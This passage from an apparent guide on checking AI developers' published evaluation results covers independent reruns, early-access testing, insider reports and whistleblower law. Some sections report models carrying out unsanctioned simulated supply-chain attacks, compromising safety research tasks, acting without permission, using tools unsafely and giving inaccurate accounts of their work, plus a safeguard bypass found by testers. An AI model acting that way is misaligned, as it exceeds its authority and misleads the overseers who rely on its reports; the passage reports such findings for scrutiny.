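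People who don't run scorecards or trackers found most of the well-known gaps. Reporters exposed the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the changed figures for GPT-6 Astra, and two outside researchers pointed out the missing results for OpenAI's Pro models. The AI Safety Index mostly repeats what others have published. Axios led its July 2026 article with the finding that companies had weakened their promises to pause development, but Anthropic had openly dropped its own promise in February.

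The survey is the main exception, and it depends on the companies' cooperation. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the companies' participation "shows that they care", since more than half had taken part after little interest at first. Participation has grown over the longer run, but five of eight companies answered in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026. xAI, which had always answered before, did not reply in 2026.

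## Testing the released model independently

Most trackers work from documents the companies wrote, but an outsider who runs the released model gets new evidence. If the outsider's score is far below the published one, the developer probably tested a different version or used different settings. Testing can also reveal an ability that no system card covers, as when two researchers accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro.

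### How to rerun a published test

1. Choose a published score on a test that outsiders can obtain.
2. Find out which model version and reasoning level the developer used, and buy access to the same ones.
3. Copy the other settings, including the tools, the number of attempts, the limit on how much text the model may produce and the rule for marking an answer correct.
4. Run the test and record every question that returned no answer.
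5. Check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
6. Send the developer the result and ask what differed.

A tester's own marking rule can distort a score. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout 36 points on its index in April 2025. It raised the score to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

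Missing answers can also lower a model's score. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, network errors or timeouts affected eight of them, and Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved those eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch lists these failures in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so readers can take them into account.

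### OpenAI's o3 and the size of a real gap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and said it solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, while existing models solved 2%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published the result of its own FrontierMath test, in which o3 scored about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

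A reader needs the number of problems to tell whether chance could explain the gap. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors.

- Epoch used 290 problems. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/290), or 1.8 percentage points, so the interval is 6.5% to 13.5%.
- OpenAI probably used an older set of 180 problems. The standard error is √(0.252 × 0.748/180), or 3.2 points, so the interval is 18.9% to 31.5%.
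- The gap is 15.2 points. Its standard error is √(1.8² + 3.2²), or 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors wide. Chance would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 tries.

The same calculation gives a much wider interval on a small test. Epoch measured Gemini 3 Pro at 19% on the 48 problems of Tier 4, so the interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. If Google had claimed 28%, Epoch's result could not have refuted it.

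The change in problem set can't explain the o3 gap either. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the newer set contains all 180 older problems and all 29 correct answers came from them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older set.

Epoch also suggested that the scores differed because OpenAI had used more powerful software around the model and more computation. Epoch's own settings may have lowered its score too. In November 2025 it raised its limit on how much text a model could process tenfold, because models kept reaching the old limit.

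OpenAI's replies support this. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the December figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" and that OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for speed. OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%. So OpenAI had published a figure close to what customers would get, but the higher one attracted the attention.

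The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzle benchmarks, found a similar gap. In December it tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

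OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists further differences: OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, offered less computation with the released version, and adjusted that version for chat and other products.

ARC Prize could not get a reliable score for the released model at its high setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. Because it returned answers to easier tasks first, the 82% figure would have been misleading if published alone, as it would have seemed to confirm the December claim. Counting the 63 missing answers as failures would lower the score to about 30%, below the score at the low setting. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

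FrontierMath was not fully independent of OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of its questions. Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns these questions and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Fortune (2025) called the arrangement "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". That access could have inflated any OpenAI score on the test, but it doesn't by itself explain why the released model did so much worse than the preview.

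The tested o3 is confirmed to differ from the released one. People dispute whether OpenAI misled anyone, because it mentioned the unusual computation when it made the claim.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it heavily promoted its Maverick model's second-place rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Testers then found that Maverick did much worse on other platforms, and Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version" on the leaderboard. The released version ranked 32nd once LMArena added it.

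In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, that version fell only from second to fifth, so style explains just part of its advantage. The released model's drop to 32nd also overstates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

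Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed uneven performance on services that had not finished setting up the models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions, which is a separate charge from entering a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was criticising Meta's AI division as he left, but LMArena's ranking had already confirmed the substitution on one benchmark. He claimed that it went beyond that benchmark.

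A company can also raise its score by entering many private versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. If a company entered 27 equally good versions and published only the top score, that score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The count alone doesn't show that Meta chose its entry this way, but a reader who sees only the published score can't correct it for the other versions.

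### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and published very different scores for two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents a task to a model and manages what it remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its earlier reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, and it scored 99.9% for $19,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

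The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping past reasoning and compressing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

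Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had done this. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. If OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score to about 23%, Astra would still be far ahead.

OpenAI can reasonably defend the higher score, because developers who build on its models can use the same memory features. ARC Prize's Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since every model runs under the same conditions. For dangerous abilities, the higher score would matter more, because an attacker could choose the best software available.

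ARC Prize measured both scores itself, so neither result was altered. The problem was that the headline left out the harness. The opening of OpenAI's Japanese launch post gives 99.9% without naming the harness. The other Astra figures that changed on launch day are a separate case because they came from OpenAI.

### When the tester gets early access

Anyone can buy access to a model and run a mathematics test. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to rerun because the released model refuses many of the tasks, and the company may suspend accounts that repeatedly submit them. Serious outside testing therefore often requires a special version that only the developer can supply. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute two versions, a "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refused fewer cyber requests.

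The table compares what OpenAI published about three models with what the outside evaluators published or what readers still don't know.

| Evaluator and model | OpenAI's account | Different or missing |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, GPT-5.5's attack ability | 66.7% on expert tasks; 1 of 10 network attacks completed | The institute later published 71.4% and 2 of 10 |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5's safeguards | Testers got past them; the institute could not check the final version | What went wrong, and whether the institute's bypass still worked at launch |
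| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra | 0% of attempts went beyond the authorised target | The institute found unauthorised attacks more often than with earlier OpenAI models |
| METR, gpt-oss-120b | 9 of 17 recommendations adopted | METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed |

The differences in GPT-5.5's attack scores are small. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's later figures. OpenAI did not state the number of expert tasks next to the scores, but readers can infer it from the margins of error. A score of 90.5% with a margin of 12.9 points fits 21 tasks. The averages also fit five attempts at each task, or 105 in total, so the rise from 66.7% to 71.4% would be five more successes.

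Those five successes changed the ranking. OpenAI's April card placed GPT-5.5 second on this measure, while the institute's publication placed it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 68.6%. The institute probably ran more attempts after OpenAI finished the card.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found a method that bypassed the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because of a "configuration issue" in the version OpenAI provided.

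OpenAI wrote that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity bypass from its other outside testing campaigns. The card does not include the same claim about the institute's bypass, and a test against known attacks provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the configuration problem or why it released the model before the institute could repeat the check.

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. He acknowledged that they might be robust and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection, but he objected that the institute could not stop or delay the release. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the failed check in its system card, because readers might otherwise have assumed that the institute had approved the final version.

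OpenAI's and the UK AI Security Institute's accounts of Astra seem to conflict. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" and cited a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. On September 28, the institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

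Both findings can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. Sol looked much worse in OpenAI's test and much better in the institute's, so neither score reliably measures whether a model stays within its limits in general. The launch post's alignment passage gives only the favourable result.

OpenAI probably did not hide the institute's simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of Astra's safety results by the software security company Socket, described it in early September, weeks before the institute published its own report. Socket also noted that in a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra's behaviour led to 34 serious warnings and Sol's to 73, although Astra searched for login credentials more often.

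Simula found the same problem of emphasis in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card included tests by the UK institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula argued that the card gave this result little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had made the model look better than the evidence showed. It saw similar regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation. Readers looking for unfavourable results should therefore read the sections on outside testing before the introduction.

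### What evaluators agree to in return

Early access usually comes with conditions, and few evaluators describe them as openly as METR did in its note on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. OpenAI had trained copies of the model for dangerous tasks to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the method of these experiments but did not test the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI to review and approve its text.

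METR wrote that the approval process left its conclusions unchanged but led to one material edit. In a passage about OpenAI's danger thresholds, METR's draft had mentioned differences between an early version of OpenAI's paper on the experiments and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats pre-release drafts as confidential. Readers can tell from METR's footnote that the versions differed, but not how. For anyone trying to detect altered results, this confidentiality requirement is the most important restriction in the agreement, because METR was one of the few outsiders who had seen both versions.

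OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned the tests themselves and could be carried out within 14 business days. The experiments covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR and OpenAI give slightly different counts of adopted recommendations, probably because of one request. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, and METR classed the request as only partly addressed. A reader who saw only OpenAI's total of nine would not know that the criteria were still secret.

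Confidential access can still improve the published results. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, the test of errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. Someone who read only the finished system card would have been unlikely to spot the error.

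Other evaluators have negotiated better terms. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept full control over what it published. OpenAI also gave ARC Prize credits to test o3, and ARC Prize still reported that the released model performed well below the preview. Payment can bias an evaluator, but a developer's right to approve the text affects readers more directly, because the developer can use it to remove findings.

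### Results that outsiders cannot rerun

Some results are too expensive for most outsiders to check. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said the organization spent more than $50,000 trying to test o3's high setting and got answers to fewer than half the tasks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, quoted him in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, and ARC Prize's own report confirms the missing answers.

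Some reported results depend on things that customers can't buy. Simula found this was true of some of the strongest results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It saw similar practices across the industry, so a failure to match a headline score is weak evidence against any one company.

When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could run the two models, because the company had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. Outsiders who want to check a score therefore can't assume the model will stay available.

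Simula also reported that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Such a safeguard may prevent misuse, but it undermines rerunning tests as a check. A tester who got a lower score than the one in the card would not know whether Anthropic had exaggerated its result or the safeguard had lowered the new score.

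## Accounts from insiders and reporters

Rerunning a test can show what a released model does, but not how long the company tested it or what its managers knew when they approved the release. Current and former employees and outside testers sometimes tell reporters these details. Their accounts are hard to check because most won't give their names and few can hand over documents.

### What insiders can add

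Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer, accurately reports the scores of five biology tests in the card for Tern 4, all below its threshold. An employee might still add that the team had four days to run the tests, that two results arrived after managers had approved the release, or that the head of product overruled a researcher who wanted another week.

Most employees see only part of the process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Such a source can correctly describe a gap in one team's work without knowing that another team covered it. Newspapers also use "familiar with the matter" both for sources who witnessed the events and for those who heard about them from a colleague, so readers often can't tell how direct a source's knowledge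 is.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post relied on three people who feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and that "we basically failed at the process".

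A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed with the Post that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said it was long enough to complete them. The team had held dry runs in the weeks before and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested.

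OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The critics and the company agree that the testing took a week, but whether that was enough remains disputed. The fallback plan is a good response to the criticism that nothing could have stopped the launch, but a weaker one to the criticism that testing was rushed, because the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

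None of the Post's sources claimed that OpenAI had hidden a bad score, and many employees had expected the model to pass. The Wall Street Journal made a more serious claim in September 2024, reporting that an analysis completed after the launch had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion.

The official record is different. In OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed a release. There are at least three ways to reconcile the two accounts:

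- OpenAI may have reduced the problem between the analysis and the card, since the card gives ratings after safeguards.
- The sources may have meant a lower limit. In the card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's text had marginally crossed from low to medium.
- The analysis may have produced a "high" rating that OpenAI later revised or left out.

Only the third possibility would be an omitted result, and readers can't tell which is correct without seeing the analysis, so the case is unresolved. A safety researcher unconnected with OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to test before release, so two honest analyses could also disagree.

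### Microsoft's GPT-4 trial in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them on several models, including GPT-4.

In a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. As an example, he said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that the board had not approved the test.

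Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and pointed out that the claim about the tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. That was a fair reading at the time, since Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

Traces of the trial had been public much longer. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange but found that it resembled what users of the new Bing were reporting three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, and Semafor published its statement that the tests in India had used "earlier models". In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had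 warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. An outsider could work out from these reports that a strange chatbot had been running in India, but only insiders could identify the model and tell whether the board had approved it.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It found that Microsoft had gone ahead with the test without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam reports that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If the April 2026 date is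 right, the denial had stood for about 22 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, also treated the investigation as confirmation of the story.

The confirmation that Madhyamam describes is only that Microsoft used GPT-4. The claim that the safety board had not approved it still depends on the insiders' accounts. But Microsoft had answered the allegation by denying that it used GPT-4, and that denial no longer holds. Its 2023 statement about the safety board may still be literally true, because a review before GPT-4's public release in March 2023 would count as a review of GPT-4, even if users in India had been talking to the model since November.

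### OpenAI's testing time in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless" and that testers had been given six months for GPT-4.

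A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were practically identical to the final versions.

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter, and told the paper that automated tests had made the process more efficient. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which makes a case for automated tests and was published within days of the article. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote the same month that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. The shorter schedule is therefore well supported, but its effect on quality is disputed.

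City AM's summary overstates one claim. It says some researchers thought OpenAI was no longer rigorously testing for risks such as biological weapons, but the company's card for o3, published days later, reported four biology tests. The evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that OpenAI was not testing fine-tuned versions of every model for worst-case misuse. Insiders described this practice shortly before OpenAI's new framework dropped the promise to do that testing.

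GPT-4's six-month testing period is also a less reliable standard than it seems. If it ended with the release in March 2023, Microsoft's trial in India took place in the middle of it. Testers had a long time to study the model, but some members of the public were already using it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

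According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that gain against the risk that a more persistent model would exceed its authority.

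Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a shelved model may never get one. SB 53 likewise requires developers to publish test results when they deploy a model. Press reports may therefore be the only public record of the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra. They contain no scores, and their main source, Jain, was also the official responsible for the safety work. Her account is credible because it was unwelcome news for her employer a day before its annual developer conference. But it also showed the company acting responsibly, and OpenAI could choose which findings to describe.

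OpenAI's next release provides some indirect support for Jain's account. In November, OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which resembles one of the faults Jain described in the shelved model. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1.

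### Why insiders stay silent

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. Because the terms covered criticism in general, they could stop a former tester from calling a published evaluation misleading, even if the tester revealed no secrets.

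Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman confirmed the terms existed. Altman wrote that OpenAI "never clawed anything back" and that he had not known about the provision. The provision could still have deterred former employees, who had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not use it.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that US law offers whistleblowers. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement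 terms. The SEC normally keeps such complaints confidential, but this one became public because a letter about it reached the press.

On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask about the company's whistleblower protections and whether federal intervention was necessary, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

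Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated June 4, 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to the Whistleblowers Blog, and six signed anonymously. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, later attached the letter to his Senate testimony (Saunders 2024).

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

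- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last principle matters most for missing evaluation results, because an unpublished score is almost always confidential. Companies reasonably object that an employee who publishes the full results of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and might misjudge whether the other reporting routes had failed. The anonymous route in the second principle avoids much of that danger, provided that whoever receives the report understands it.

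### Protections available now

SB 53 adopts part of what the letter asked for. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and may not retaliate if they do. These protections apply when the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform their directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

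The law would probably cover an employee who reported today that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework, because failing to follow the framework is now a violation. Three limits matter:

- "Covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester on a preparedness team should qualify, but an outside contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach.
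- The protected recipients do not include journalists. Nearly everyone who supplied the accounts of GPT-4o, the India trial and the 2025 testing cuts spoke to the press.
- A dropped test for bias or persuasion would usually fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also prohibited retaliation against people who report breaches of the Act. It covers disclosure to the press only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act. A tester in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law would probably offer little help against an American employer, so anonymity would be the main protection.

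Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security flaws, violations or serious dangers to regulators or Congress, and companies could not make them sign those rights away. Covering contractors would close the largest gap in SB 53 for outside testers.

Both channels depend on confidentiality, so it is difficult to tell how much people use them. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised totals every year, but only from January 2027. The best-known public complaint under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex, came from the Midas Project, which relied on a published system card rather than an insider.

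### How reliable the accounts are

The table lists the five main accounts. The delay runs from the event to the first prominent press report about it.

| Account | Delay | Who spoke | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tested in a week | About 2 months | Three unnamed people and an unnamed OpenAI representative | Length confirmed; adequacy disputed |
| GPT-4o above the persuasion limit | Up to 4 months | Unnamed people | Unresolved |
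| GPT-4 trial in India without approval | About 18 months | One named former employee, later others | Use of GPT-4 confirmed; missing approval rests on insiders |
| OpenAI's testing cut from months to days | Unclear, probably weeks | Eight unnamed staff and outside testers | Shorter testing well supported; harm to quality disputed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Days or weeks | A named OpenAI executive | Decision confirmed; scores unpublished |

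No company has shown any of the five accounts to be mistaken. That is a good record, but the sample is small and skewed towards stories that newspapers thought strong enough to print. Kokotajlo, the named source in the India case, was less well placed than the unnamed sources in the GPT-4o case. He was passing on what colleagues had told him, while at least one of the Post's unnamed sources described a process from the inside.

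The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent. Eight people who heard the same complaint at the same meeting are little better than one. The Financial Times' sources are more persuasive because they included both staff and outside testers, who would have different views of the schedule. The Post had even better evidence for the one-week figure, because the company's representative had a strong reason to contest it and didn't.

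Even a true account is less useful when it comes late. The public was already using GPT-4o and GPT-4 when the reports about them appeared, so a warning about GPT-4o's tests could no longer affect its release. The Financial Times article came out days before OpenAI released o3, which left little time to act on it. The report on GPT-6.1 Astra came before release only because OpenAI had already decided not to release the model.

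Many of the insiders who speak out have a grievance. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over its approach to safety and put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, so he had strong reasons to see a missed review as part of a pattern. Yann LeCun criticised Meta's Llama 4 results as he was leaving the company. These circumstances don't make their claims false, and Kokotajlo had risked a financial loss to stay free to speak. But people who thought the testing was adequate have little reason to call a reporter, so readers hear from them mainly when the company arranges it.

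Companies can also influence coverage by choosing who speaks to reporters. The preparedness representative and Jain both gave useful details that critics had not, such as the fallback plan. But both were describing their own teams' work, and reporters could not inspect the records behind it.

All five accounts concern OpenAI or its models, partly because of which companies' staff speak publicly. Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the open letter came from OpenAI, and the dispute over its exit agreements drew reporters to its former staff. A company with few public critics may test more carefully, or it may have fewer departures and stricter contracts. The lack of similar stories about Google or xAI is therefore weak evidence that their testing was better.

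Insiders have described decisions much more fully than missing results, and none of the five accounts includes an unpublished score. The persuasion story comes closest, but it gives neither the score nor the limit that GPT-4o supposedly exceeded. A reporter who reaches a source with access to the records should ask for the test's name, the date of the result, the checkpoint and the score, which could be compared with the system card.

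## Court records, legislators and regulators

A company that receives a subpoena must hand over the records or persuade a judge that it need not, whereas an insider chooses what to tell a reporter. Courts and some public bodies can also make executives answer questions under oath. An outsider could use these powers to find out whether a developer skipped a test or withheld its result. But the records go first to the opposing party or an official, and most never reach the public.

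### How a company's records become public

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side must show the other the documents that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. Suppose a family sues Tern, the imaginary developer, because their son harmed himself after long conversations with Tern 4. Tern's internal test records could reach the public in five steps.

1. The family's lawyers ask for Tern's tests of how the model responds to users in distress. Tern can object, and a judge then decides. The lawyers would probably not get the 40 hacking exercises that Tern left out of its card, because those have nothing to do with the son.
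2. Tern hands over the files, usually under a protective order. This is a judge's order that bars the recipients from sharing material marked confidential.
3. The lawyers question Tern's staff under oath in depositions, which they record on video or in a transcript. They can also send subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony, to people outside the case.
4. One side attaches some of the documents to a motion. Anyone can then read them, unless the judge agrees to seal the filing.
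5. At trial, the judge decides which exhibits and testimony the jury may see, and most of that becomes public.

Tern can settle at any point. The files would then normally stay under the protective order.

Regulators and state attorneys general can send subpoenas before they sue anyone. They normally keep the documents confidential unless they bring a case.

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, makes allegations that the plaintiff doesn't yet have to prove. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A ruling that lets a case continue therefore doesn't confirm the allegations.

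### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The three-week trial began in late April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland.

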